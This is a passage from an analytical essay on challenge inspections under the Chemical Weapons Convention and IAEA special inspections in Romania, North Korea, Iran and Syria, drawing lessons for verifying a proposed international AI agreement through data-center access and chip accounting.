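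The difference is smaller in practice than on paper. For some locations, a state that cannot provide access need only make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means. Article 7 also lets states say in advance where they may want managed access. If an AI agreement copied this provision, the parties could save time by settling the rules for a sensitive server room before anyone made an accusation.

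### Warrants and the president's power to refuse

A government that wants to admit inspectors may not have the legal power to make a private company let them in. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and requires probable cause for a warrant. A 1991 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, part of the US military, warned that inspections on American soil would pose "unprecedented legal difficulties". According to Tucker, the US government must obtain a criminal warrant if a site's owner refuses entry. If a site has several owners and all of them refuse, it needs a warrant for each.

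This is hard to reconcile with the rules on requesting an inspection, which let the requesting state withhold its most sensitive intelligence. American officials might have to seek a warrant with little more than another government's accusation. If the judge refused, the United States would not be in breach of the convention on the American reading, because paragraph 41 allows for constitutional limits. It would still have to provide whatever access it lawfully could and look for other ways to resolve the concern. Asada worries that states could use this exception to restrict inspections. The convention forbids using it to hide a violation, but he doubts how effective that rule would be in practice.

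Other countries have made entry easier. Under Australia's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994*, inspectors need the occupier's consent or a warrant. A magistrate can issue the warrant if sworn information shows that using the inspection powers is reasonably necessary for the challenge inspection. The magistrate does not need reason to suspect a crime, which an ordinary search under the same law requires, and officers may use reasonable force to carry out the warrant. Britain's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* lets a minister authorize the inspection, which gives the team the access rights in the treaty. Japan can fine an owner who refuses but does not use warrants to compel entry, which Asada thinks leaves more room for an inspection to fail.

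Besides requiring warrants, the 1998 American law that implements the convention allows the president, under Section 307, to deny an inspection of any facility in the United States if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security interests. The convention contains no such right, as Arms Control Law's *Novichok and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018) confirms. Asada argues that the United States did not violate the convention by passing the law but would violate it if a president used the law to block an inspection. At a 2003 conference to review the convention, the United States accused Iran of keeping chemical weapons, and Iran responded by accusing the United States of violations that included its implementing legislation.

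Defenders of the power can cite paragraph 41, which allows a state to take the measures necessary to protect national security. But that right applies under managed access, so it covers what inspectors see at a site, not whether they may come. A more practical defense is that any president would turn inspectors away from a site whose exposure could do grave harm, whatever the law said, and that Section 307 merely makes this explicit. The British trials weaken that argument because they suggest that a well-prepared government can offer some access even to its most sensitive buildings.

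Governments can also face legal obstacles to getting inspectors into their sites abroad. If a member of the convention has a military base in a country that has not joined, it must do everything necessary to get inspectors in. If the host country still refuses, the member only has to show that it tried. An AI agreement between two countries could have the same problem if either used data centers in a third.

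## Special inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. In 1971 the IAEA's Board approved a model for these safeguards agreements, known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. On routine visits, inspectors may go only to agreed points inside facilities that the state has declared. Paragraph 73 of the model lets the agency seek wider access through special inspections.

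### What paragraphs 73 and 77 allow

Paragraph 73 gives two grounds for a special inspection. The first is to check a special report, which a state must send the agency if an unusual incident may have caused a loss of nuclear material. Under the second, broader ground, the agency may seek a special inspection if it considers that information from the state, including the state's explanations and the results of routine inspections, "is not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities". An inspection is special if it exceeds the planned amount of routine inspection or requires access to information or places beyond what routine inspectors are allowed.

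The broader ground only requires the agency to find that it cannot do its job with the information it has. Inconsistent accounts can therefore be enough, even if the agency cannot show that anyone has cheated.

Under paragraph 77, the agency and the state must first consult. The agency may then carry out extra inspections at the usual places, but it needs the state's agreement to see additional information or enter additional locations. If the state refuses, the disagreement goes to the agreement's ordinary dispute procedure. Under paragraph 18, the Board can bypass that procedure and call on the state to grant access without delay if it decides, on a report from the Director General, that access is "essential and urgent" for verifying that nobody has diverted nuclear material. If the state still refuses, paragraph 19 lets the Board declare that the agency cannot rule out diversion and report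 this to the UN Security Council.

No government has to accuse another to start a special inspection, but the inspected state is in a much stronger position than in a challenge inspection, which it has no right to refuse. A special inspection of an undeclared place needs the state's consent, and even the Board can only "call upon" the state to give it. Under the model agreement, the agency is to give notice as promptly as possible after the consultations, with no deadline in hours.

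### Iraq and the Board's "rare occasions"

The IAEA did not use its power to conduct special inspections for two decades. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, explain that people came to see these inspections as confrontational, and to think they should be pursued only if the Director General could present a compelling case to the Board.

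Iraq's undeclared nuclear work showed the risk of this caution. At the Tuwaitha research center, inspectors visited three declared facilities while Iraq separated plutonium and tested uranium enrichment equipment elsewhere on the same site. The IAEA found out only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave it far wider powers in Iraq. At least one government had suspected before the war that there was an undeclared enrichment plant at Tarmiya. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the agency could have followed up even if that government had shared its suspicion, because a special inspection would have required much stronger evidence.

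In November 1991 the secretariat asked the Board to recognize that special inspections could extend to undeclared places. It also wanted to use outside information, including scientific journals, export records and governments' intelligence. On February 25, 1992, the Board reaffirmed the right to make special inspections but added that they "should only occur on rare occasions". It did not mention outside information, and Germany and Belgium objected to the omission.

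The Board may have meant that violations would be rare, or that special inspections should be a last resort even when the agency suspected a violation. Rosenthal and colleagues find the record unclear on which it meant. A Director General who wanted to avoid a fight with the Board had good reason to assume the second, stricter meaning.

### Romania's invitation

The first special inspection came within months, at Romania's request. In May 1992, the country's new government asked the IAEA to clarify what its communist predecessor had done. Scientists under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu had separated plutonium in experiments that Romania never reported, according to *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria* (Heinonen, 2010). The Director General reported the results in September. Olli Heinonen, who once headed the IAEA's safeguards department, recalls that the affair did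 not make headlines.

The Romanian case shows that a special inspection can quietly correct a state's nuclear record. It provides little evidence about whether special inspections work when a state resists, because the Romanian government volunteered the consent that paragraph 77 requires and had no obvious reason to keep Ceaușescu's secrets.

The IAEA may not need a special inspection when a state cooperates. South Africa joined the treaty in 1991 and let inspectors visit any location they considered necessary. The inspectors asked about a nuclear test shaft hidden under a concrete pad in the Kalahari Desert. Their questions contributed to South Africa's decision to disclose, in 1993, that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. Heinonen adds that the IAEA could have used its special inspection power in South Korea and Libya, but both countries gave it the access it wanted.

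### North Korea's refusal

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect on April 10, 1992, and the country declared its nuclear material the following month. The declaration included less than 100 grams of plutonium, which North Korea said it had separated from used reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990.

Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste left from separating it. The mix of isotopes in plutonium depends partly on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, and plutonium and waste from the same fuel should indicate the same history. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), inconsistencies began to emerge in July 1992. The plutonium matched neither the fuel's declared history nor the waste. Wipe samples from the processing equipment also indicated several separation operations rather than one. North Korea might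 therefore have had more plutonium than it declared, and the agency could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

More waste samples could help show how much fuel North Korea had processed. The United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two undeclared structures near the plant. The structures looked like disguised waste stores. In September 1992 North Korea let officials briefly visit one of the sites, where they saw what appeared to be a one-story building under military control. Later information indicated that it also had an underground level.

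Months of talks followed. North Korea said the sites were military and objected that the agency was using information from a third party. IAEA officials replied that a site's military status did not exempt it from inspection, and that their own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration.

On February 9, 1993, Director General Hans Blix formally requested access under paragraph 73. He asked for historical records and permission to enter and sample two sites, the military building and a place across the road from a waste store that inspectors had already seen. When North Korea did not agree, he took the case to the Board. The secretariat showed members the American satellite images, and Rosenthal and colleagues describe the members as "stunned to silence". On February 25 the Board declared access essential and urgent and told Blix to report back within a month.

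Blix did not need the Board's permission to make the request. A speaker in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an interview series from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, says the secretariat already had the authority but wanted political support. The speaker considers the use of another government's intelligence the more important precedent.

North Korea announced on March 12 that it would withdraw from the treaty, although its safeguards agreement would remain in force for three months. Blix offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets as long as inspectors could still do their work, including taking samples. North Korea refused. On April 1 the Board found the country in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which on May 11 called on North Korea to comply.

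That did not get inspectors into the two sites, and they were losing their ordinary access too. The UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993) records that an inspection team left in August after North Korea allowed it to do only part of its work. Direct talks with the United States eventually produced a deal to freeze the Yongbyon nuclear facilities under IAEA supervision. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

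In North Korea's case, the IAEA took about seven months after finding the first inconsistencies to formally request a special inspection, and another 51 days to take the matter to the Security Council. A chemical weapons challenge inspection, by contrast, should get inspectors into an undeclared site within five days of the minimum notice. The delay gave North Korea ample time to move or hide evidence, though buried radioactive waste is harder to remove than documents.

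The request still gave the Board the basis for its finding of non-compliance. The IAEA could not prove that North Korea had hidden plutonium, but it could show that North Korea had denied access that the Board had declared essential, which was itself a violation.

North Korea's reaction is less encouraging for Daley's proposed AI treaty, which relies on a neutral secretariat to request access. North Korea accused IAEA officials of joining a hostile country's "plot" against it. Although the request came from international staff, North Korea treated it as an enemy's accusation, especially since some of the evidence came from the United States.

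### How complementary access reduced the need

Complementary access under the 1997 Model Additional Protocol gave inspectors an easier way to reach many of the places that had previously required a special inspection. The agency can make selective visits to declared nuclear sites and places such as uranium mines to check for undeclared nuclear material or activity. It can also visit closed facilities to confirm that they are out of use.

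Elsewhere, the agency can ask for access only to resolve a question or inconsistency, and it must normally give the state a chance to explain first, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. At a place the state has not declared, inspectors start by taking environmental samples and can use other methods if the samples do not resolve the question.

The protocol requires the agency to give at least 24 hours' written notice, with reasons. If inspectors are already on a nuclear site for another inspection, they can ask to see any other place there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Under these rules, an inspector at one of Tuwaitha's declared reactors could have asked to enter a neighboring building that afternoon. The agency could have asked to visit Tarmiya on the basis of an unresolved question, without having to persuade the Board.

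But complementary access works only in states that have accepted the protocol. In March 2009, according to Rosenthal and colleagues, six treaty members without nuclear weapons but with more than one nuclear facility had not adopted it: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. Staying out is not evidence of cheating, but the IAEA may need a special inspection to enter an undeclared place in such a country without an invitation. Complementary access therefore replaced special inspections in many of the easier cases, and special inspections were left for states that had declined to give inspectors broader access.

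### Iran since June 2025

Iran applied the protocol without ratifying it, but stopped in February 2021. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors found evidence of past nuclear work at three places they visited. Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, recounts that they did not find Iran's explanations of the nuclear material technically credible. They thought Iran might have moved material and equipment to an unknown location in late 2003 and early 2004. On June 12, 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate fully and promptly with this investigation.

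Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on June 22. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, but Tehran ended the agreement on November 20, the day the Board passed another resolution. New American and Israeli attacks began on February 28, 2026.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 4, 2026) describes how little the agency could still verify in Iran. In the latest reporting period, inspectors had entered only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, although 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities had escaped the 2025 strikes. They could not account for Iran's enriched uranium, which before the strikes included 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. Rauf notes that this amount could fit in as few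 as 16 cylinders, each about a meter long. Iran had declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan, but the agency did not know its exact location.

Six days later the Board adopted a resolution with the same title, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. The Board called information and access "essential and urgent" and told Iran to provide them "without delay". Both phrases come from paragraph 18, which the Board also used against North Korea.

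Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that the attacks had destroyed the legal, technical and operational basis for normal inspections. He also said that Iran had opened all the undamaged facilities (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*). The IAEA's report contradicts his claim about access for that spring. His practical objection is stronger, because bombed sites may contain unexploded munitions and toxic uranium compounds. These hazards would justify special safety arrangements but not keeping inspectors out indefinitely, and the Cairo agreement suggests that the two sides could have worked them out.

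On September 9, 2026, the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for failing to cooperate with the investigation of undeclared sites. It was the first such report on Iran in 20 years. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) notes that sanctions are unlikely because Russia and China, which voted against the resolution, can veto them. As of November 19, Iran had still not admitted inspectors to the bombed sites, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). That month, Iran told the agency that discussions could not proceed under American threats of attack, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*.

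The IAEA apparently never formally requested a special inspection during this dispute. Its June report describes requests for overdue reports, checks of facility designs and verification of uranium stocks, but none for a special inspection. The Board's June resolution does not cite paragraph 73 or 77 either.

Iran had declared the bombed facilities, so inspectors already had a legal right to visit them, and a special inspection would have added little except another refusal. Without the protocol, though, a special inspection is the agency's main remaining way to reach undeclared sites. If Iran moved the material to an unknown location, inspectors may not know which place to name, but they could still have used paragraph 73 to demand records, as Blix did in 1993.

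### Whether the name made it unusable

Heinonen blames a misreading of the Board's 1992 decision. He argues that special inspections should be rare because most states cooperate, but that some people took "rare" to mean the agency would never need one. He counted only two attempts by 2010, when he was urging a third at a suspected reactor in Syria that had been destroyed. He thinks the agency should use the power whenever it reaches an impasse, before the dispute becomes more complicated.

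A state determined to keep inspectors out will probably do so whether or not the agency calls the visit a special inspection. North Korea blocked ordinary inspections as well as the special one in March 1993, and Iran has kept inspectors out of facilities they have a routine right to enter.

The name "special inspection" and the Board's warning more plausibly affected the agency's willingness to ask for one. Complementary access can take inspectors to some of the same places for similar reasons, but the agency can request it without declaring that its ordinary information is inadequate. Iran admitted inspectors to three sensitive locations while it was applying the protocol, though the Board later judged its cooperation neither full nor timely.

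Fear of retaliation would also discourage requests for special inspections if they were called something else. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty just over a month after Blix's request. According to Rauf, Iran responded to a critical Board resolution in November 2024 by announcing that it would quadruple its monthly production of uranium enriched to 60 percent. A Director General has to weigh what a special inspection might reveal against the routine access that inspectors could lose if he or she requests one.

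A new name would not make the Board act faster either. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council on the day it found non-compliance, but took almost 15 months to report Iran after finding it non-compliant. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the sponsors of the September resolution described such reporting as mandatory and said the Board had repeatedly put it off to give Iran more time. It might help more to require the agency to request access once a discrepancy had gone unexplained for a fixed period. A request would then look less like an accusation, although the Board could still hesitate when a state refused.

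## Why challenge inspections went unused and what was done in Syria instead

The IAEA has tried to use its special inspections, but no government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. The OPCW confirmed this in July 2025 and said it had also received no requests for the convention's other emergency procedure, an investigation of alleged use, which sends inspectors to the scene of a suspected chemical attack.

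Governments handled the disputes of the following months in other ways. Director-General Fernando Arias reviewed these disputes in March 2026 in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Ukraine had invited OPCW experts to its territory, governments were discussing allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war, and five European governments were pursuing Russia over Navalny's death. Arias did not report a request for a challenge inspection in any of these cases.

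The threat of inspection did not deter every member from cheating, so deterrence cannot explain why nobody asked for one. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it had declared, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin, a nerve agent, in March 2017. Other governments knew about the attacks and said they knew which sites were involved, yet none of them asked for an inspection.

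### Testing the explanations

Reluctance to accuse another government can't fully explain why challenge inspections went unused, because governments accuse one another of chemical weapons violations fairly often. The United States publicly accused Iran in 2003 but never requested a challenge inspection, even though the Council's voting rules would have made one very hard to block. The United States also twice fired missiles at Syria in response to chemical attacks, so worry about offending the Syrian government probably didn't keep it from requesting an inspection there.

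When a state files a formal request instead of making its accusation in a speech, inspectors test the accusation and may find nothing. The search might fail because the accused government moved the evidence or restricted access, or because the requesting state named the wrong building. Whatever the reason, the accused government would announce that international inspectors had cleared it. The requesting state would also have to defend itself if the Council asked whether it had abused the procedure.

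This fear fits the Iranian case, but so does the simpler explanation that the American evidence was weak. Washington made its accusation only weeks after invading Iraq, where its intelligence about chemical stockpiles turned out to be wrong. When an accuser doesn't request an inspection, outsiders can't easily tell whether it considers the procedure too risky to use or is less certain than it sounds.

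Fear of retaliation is also a plausible explanation in that case. Iran answered the American accusation with one of its own, and it could have answered a request for an inspection by requesting one at a military base in the United States. The president would then have had to admit the inspectors or refuse them under Section 307. Nobody has shown that American officials held back for this reason. Fear of retaliation also explains less about Syria, which had much more to lose from an exchange of inspections than the United States did.

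Protecting intelligence sources probably matters less than it first appears, since a requesting state may leave its most sensitive information out of the request. But even the location can give a source away. If only four people knew that a certain warehouse held nerve agent, the government would know whom to question once another state asked to inspect it.

Governments have also had easier options. A country that believes it is the victim of a chemical attack can invite the OPCW to its own territory for a technical assistance visit. The accused state cannot block the visit, and the accuser doesn't have to guess where the weapons are. Three such visits to Ukraine confirmed that samples from the battlefield contained CS, a tear gas that the convention bans as a method of warfare. The OPCW has run other ad hoc operations in Germany, Iraq, Malaysia and the United Kingdom. These visits can identify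 the chemical used, but they don't give inspectors access to the laboratory that made it.

States can address disputes that do not involve an attack through consultations under Article IX or informal channels. Trapp describes earlier cases in which the OPCW brought states back into compliance through informal clarification, technical help or Council decisions with specific targets. He thinks these methods worked well until the use of sarin and chlorine in Syria. They suited governments that were willing to fix a problem once someone pointed it out.

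I think challenge inspections went unused for most of the convention's history mainly because governments had quieter methods, and in the hard cases mainly because governments feared an inspection would find nothing. Sudan is an example of a dispute that governments neither resolved quietly nor raised as a formal accusation. Arias told the Council that he had received no "sufficiently substantiated request" for further work there and that the secretariat could not act on its own initiative.

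Past disuse may also discourage future requests. OPCW inspectors normally serve for no more than seven years, so several generations of them have trained for challenge inspections without taking part in one. The secretariat still runs exercises, and in May 2025 it put 13 inspectors through complex scenarios in Slovakia using live chemical agents. It also obtained permission to rehire former inspectors because it was losing expertise to the time limit. Even so, the first government to request a challenge inspection would rely on an organization that has only rehearsed the procedure.

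### Douma and the inspection nobody requested

On April 7, 2018, a Syrian government helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on an apartment building in Douma, one of the last towns rebels still held. The attack killed about 43 people and injured more than 500. A week later, the United States, France and Britain fired more than 100 missiles at three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons program, including the Barzah research center outside Damascus.

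In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden argues that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection instead. He builds on a question from Paul Walker, an arms control expert at Green Cross International, who asked why the United States didn't send inspectors if it knew enough about these places to bomb them. If the allies had filed a request the day after the attack and given the minimum notice, the convention would have required Syria to let inspectors into even an undeclared site before the missile strikes.

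But inspectors had already been to Barzah. In November 2016 the Executive Council ordered inspections there twice a year, with sampling and "unfettered access" to all buildings and rooms. On January 19, 2017, the secretariat told Syria that a team would come on January 29. Two days before the team was due to set out, Syria asked for a postponement on security grounds. The inspectors did not get in until February 25, and they did not inspect every area. After another visit that November, the OPCW reported that the samples showed no scheduled chemicals and that inspectors had seen nothing inconsistent with the convention.

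Greengarden cites the clean result to question why the allies bombed Barzah, but he also cites the delay and the partial access to argue that Syria could have hidden the evidence. The second argument, which weakens the first, is more persuasive because more than five weeks' warning was ample time to move some gas cylinders. But the first shows why a government might fear an inspection that finds nothing, since critics could use the November inspection against the allies even though the allies had not requested it.

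A challenge inspection would have given Syria days to prepare instead of weeks, but it would not have given inspectors stronger rights inside the buildings. The Council's order already entitled them to enter every room, whereas under managed access they would have had to negotiate access. They still missed some areas, and the OPCW's report gives no reason. Syria could also have cited the same security concerns during a challenge inspection.

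Chlorine made the task harder still because it is an ordinary industrial chemical, and a stock of it violates the convention only if someone intends to use it as a weapon. Finding sarin at an undeclared site would have been strong evidence of a violation, since sarin has essentially no use outside chemical warfare. Staff at Barzah said the center did pharmaceutical research. Inspectors who found chlorine there would have needed purchase records, matching cylinders or witnesses to connect it to the attack.

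Syria might also have refused to admit the inspectors, but that possibility is a good argument for having requested an inspection. A refusal would have been a clear violation within days, whether or not anyone could prove who attacked Douma. It would not have led to UN sanctions, because Russia was protecting Syria in the Security Council, but the OPCW's members could have considered suspending Syria's voting rights in 2018 instead of 2021. That is a modest gain, but a request would also have been far less drastic than a missile strike, and states could have done both.

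### The four bodies that investigated Syria

Governments and the OPCW instead built a set of investigations specifically for Syria. These were based on a decision that the Executive Council adopted on September 27, 2013, and that the UN Security Council backed the same day in Resolution 2118. The decision went beyond the convention's ordinary rules by, among other things, telling the secretariat to inspect any site that a member state identified as part of the Syrian program, unless the Director-General thought an inspection unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. A government that suspected a Syrian site could therefore seek an inspection without invoking Article IX.

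| Body | Question | Authority | Results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declaration Assessment Team, from 2014 | Was Syria's declaration complete? | 2013 Council decision, Resolution 2118 | 26 outstanding issues, 7 of them resolved by May 2026 |
| Fact-Finding Mission, from 2014 | Did someone use a toxic chemical as a weapon? | Council decisions and Resolution 2209, 2015 | Findings on whether use occurred, without naming a culprit |
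| Joint Investigative Mechanism, 2015–2017 | Who was responsible? | Resolution 2235 | Four attacks attributed to the government, two to Islamic State |
| Investigation and Identification Team, from 2018 | Who was responsible, in cases the mechanism had not reported on? | Decision of the member states, June 2018 | Six attacks attributed to the government, one to Islamic State |

The Declaration Assessment Team compared Syria's declaration with documents, samples and interviews, and asked the government to explain the gaps. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the secretariat counted 27 chemical weapons production facilities in the country. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27, and other countries destroyed the chemicals that Syria shipped out in 2014. The government repeatedly amended its declaration under questioning, but its answers often raised new problems. The OPCW's *Progress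 in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) describes the 19 unresolved issues as involving "large quantities" of possibly undeclared or unverified chemical agents and munitions.

The Fact-Finding Mission investigated alleged attacks by interviewing witnesses, collecting samples and, when possible, visiting sites. Its mandate was to determine whether someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, not who had used it. This limit made the mission easier for a divided membership to accept, but it meant that inspectors could confirm a chlorine attack from the air without saying whose aircraft had carried it out.

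The OPCW and the United Nations jointly ran the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which was responsible for identifying who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. The Security Council created it in August 2015, with Russia's support. The mechanism attributed the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, which killed more than 80 people in April 2017, to the Syrian government. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the mechanism's mandate, which expired that November. When a helicopter attacked Douma five months later, no international body had a mandate to identify who was responsible.

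In June 2018 the convention's member states, acting in a forum where no country has a veto, filled the gap by telling the secretariat to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The secretariat set up the Investigation and Identification Team, which takes up cases where the OPCW has already found that someone used or probably used chemical weapons and where the earlier mechanism did not issue a report. Trapp describes a growing controversy over whether such investigations were wise or even legal.

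The team reaches a conclusion when it has "reasonable grounds" to believe it, meaning enough reliable and corroborated information for a sensible, impartial person to conclude that something happened. This standard is lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, which a criminal court would normally need to convict. The lower standard is easier to defend here because the team's findings let governments act against a state but do not send anyone to prison. The secretariat also preserves its evidence for a separate UN body that helps prepare prosecutions.

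The findings can be specific. In January 2026 the team reported on an attack at Kafr Zeita on October 1, 2016. It found reasonable grounds to believe that a helicopter under the control of the Tiger Forces, a Syrian military unit, had dropped at least one yellow pressurized cylinder between 7:00 and 7:40 p.m. The cylinder hit a cave system and injured 35 people. The investigation took 21 months, but it started more than seven years after the attack.

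By then, the two attribution bodies had together assigned responsibility for 13 attacks, ten of them to the Syrian government. Outside researchers whom Greengarden cites documented at least 336 chemical attacks during the war and attributed about 98% of them to the government. The researchers had less access and presumably accepted weaker evidence, so the counts aren't directly comparable. Still, the official findings cover only about one in 25 of the attacks the researchers counted.

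### From a finding to a penalty

The investigations also reinforced one another. The Investigation and Identification Team's first report, in April 2020, attributed three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, two with sarin and one with chlorine, to the Syrian air force. *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) points out that the attacks took place three years after Syria's declared stockpile was destroyed. The government had therefore either kept some sarin or started making it again, and both would violate the convention. Investigators could conclude from the sarin attacks that Syria's declaration was false or out of date, without finding the factory.

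In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks and any remaining weapons, and to resolve the questions about its original declaration. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the member states suspended its rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office in the organization. Syria remained a member and kept all its obligations.

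The penalty came four years after the attacks. Identifying the culprit took three of those years, partly because the team did not exist when the attacks occurred. The penalty did not change the government's behavior either. In July 2025, Arias referred to "11 years of obstruction by the former regime" in the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General Under Agenda Item 6(C)* (2025).

### What inspectors found after Assad fell

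Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government had no interest in protecting Assad's secrets and was willing to let inspectors look for them, which allowed an unusual test of the earlier investigations. Arias visited Damascus in February 2025, and inspectors began deploying in March. Besides the 26 declared locations, the secretariat had information suggesting that more than 100 others might have been involved in the program.

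The work went slowly even with the government's help. In August 2025 inspectors took samples from deteriorating buried barrels and found a chemical warfare agent. They returned in January 2026 for four more samples, which showed a second agent. The government also handed over 34 boxes of documents containing more than 50,000 pages. In March 2026 security worsened, and the OPCW suspended its work in the country for several weeks.

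On one visit, inspectors arrived too late to examine what they had come to see. In August 2025, experts from Assad's program told the secretariat about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo that might count as chemical weapons. The secretariat and the Syrian authorities agreed to postpone the visit until it was safe, and the secretariat asked the authorities to leave the cylinders in place. When inspectors arrived on January 27, 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said they had been removed on December 24 and reportedly destroyed by a local scrapyard. At the scrapyard, inspectors saw pieces that may have come from the cylinders. The government opened an investigation.

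Arranging a visit to a known location took five months, even though the country's government wanted the OPCW there, and by then the evidence was scrap metal. A government trying to hide something could conceal far more in that time.

The main discovery came in May 2026, when inspectors visiting high-priority undeclared locations in the northern coastal and central areas found dozens of chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. They also found chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026), a report from Syria's state news agency, says some of the bombs were of the type used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun. The rockets were of the type used in the sarin attack on Ghouta, a Damascus suburb, in August 2013.

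On June 15 Syria amended its declaration. According to Hammoud, it added another production facility, a newly discovered chemical used to make nerve agents, two storage facilities and the munitions, which were empty. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. This was the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026). Arias's successor, Sabrina Dallafior, announced in November that inspectors had also identified what they believed to be production or weapons equipment.

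The Declaration Assessment Team's central judgment, which it had reported to governments for more than a decade, was that Syria's declaration was incomplete. Inspectors have now confirmed this by finding undeclared munitions, an undeclared production facility and an undeclared ingredient for nerve agents. The bombs they found in government storage are the same type as those dropped in the 2017 Ltamenah attacks, which supports the attribution of those attacks but does not prove who carried them out.

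The discoveries showed that the team had been right to distrust the declaration, but they do not yet confirm the scale of what it suspected. The team had warned of large quantities of agent as well as munitions, but the 42 bombs were empty, and the only agent reported found was traces and the contents of some buried barrels. Assad's forces may have used or destroyed the rest, it may still be at one of the many sites that inspectors haven't visited, or the team may have overestimated how much there was. None of the 19 open issues had closed by the end of June 2026.

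### Restoring Syria's vote

The 2021 suspension of Syria's rights was supposed to last until Syria had completed everything the Council demanded in 2020. That would have left the new government without those rights for years because of weapons its predecessor had hidden. In November 2025 the member states therefore allowed the Council to restore the rights in light of "any progress made", and added that this set no precedent. The Council restored them by consensus on July 9, 2026, on a proposal from Qatar with 66 co-sponsors.

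Abdulghany defends the decision in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, arguing that it rewarded real cooperation and left Syria's obligations and the criminal responsibility of individuals unchanged. On the same day, the Council approved a detailed plan for verifying the destruction of weapons at Qutayfah and arrangements for checking two storage sites. One objection is that a penalty loses force if governments lift it before the offender has met the conditions. This objection is much weaker when the people who committed the violations have lost power than it would be if a government that had hidden weapons itself got its vote back for partial cooperation.

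### What the substitutes gained and lost

The Syrian investigations avoided some of the problems that discourage challenge inspections. No single government had to publicly request each visit, because the Council had given the secretariat a standing mandate. If inspectors found nothing on a visit, this did not discredit an accuser or close the case, and they could go back.

Between 2025 and late May 2026, inspectors visited more than 20 locations in Syria and concluded that at least four might contain something Syria should have declared. That is at most about one in five, though the number may rise as laboratories and analysts finish their work. If a government had picked one of these places for a challenge inspection with no better information, inspectors would probably have found nothing undeclared, even with full access. Five inspections with a one-in-five chance each would have had about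 a two-in-three chance of at least one success, but few governments would risk four public failures for that.

The Declaration Assessment Team kept its questions open for years without resolving most of them. This also proved useful later, because inspectors had a list of issues to pursue when the new government let them in. A challenge inspection in 2018 would have ended with a report on one site.

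The drawback was that inspectors depended on the consent of the government they were investigating. Syria was obliged to give them access to every room at Barzah, but it delayed their first visit by almost four weeks, and they did not see every area. The investigations exposed the gaps in Syria's declaration but could not make Syria fill them, and the breakthrough came from a change of government that had nothing to do with the OPCW. The investigations also did not stop the attacks, since the first two bodies had been working for about four years by the time of the helicopter attack on Douma.

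These delays would be harder to tolerate under an AI agreement like Daley's, which is meant to give early warning. Chemical munitions left in a bunker in 2013 were still there in 2026, but a finding in 2026 about a training run from 2013 would come too late to serve as a warning.

Special investigations are also expensive and depend on voluntary contributions, and few suspected violations would attract as much money as the Syrian case did. Governments had given or pledged 64.3 million euros to the OPCW's current fund for Syria by May 2026, on top of more than 48 million euros for the original destruction effort.

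The arrangements used in Syria also have to be created again for each new case. The mandate to identify perpetrators applies only to Syria, and Arias told the Council that extending it to any other country would require a separate decision. So in Ukraine, OPCW laboratories can confirm that tear gas was present on the battlefield, but the secretariat has no mandate to say who used it. Article IX, by contrast, already covers every member of the convention, and a government could invoke it without asking the others to agree on a new investigation.

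## Gaps in chip and energy accounts as grounds for inspection

Raising a suspicion through accounts can be less accusatory than requesting a challenge inspection, because both sides can check the arithmetic. The inspected state declares what it has, inspectors count it, and any gap needs an explanation. The IAEA has long kept such accounts of uranium and plutonium, and Daley's secretariat would do the same for chips.

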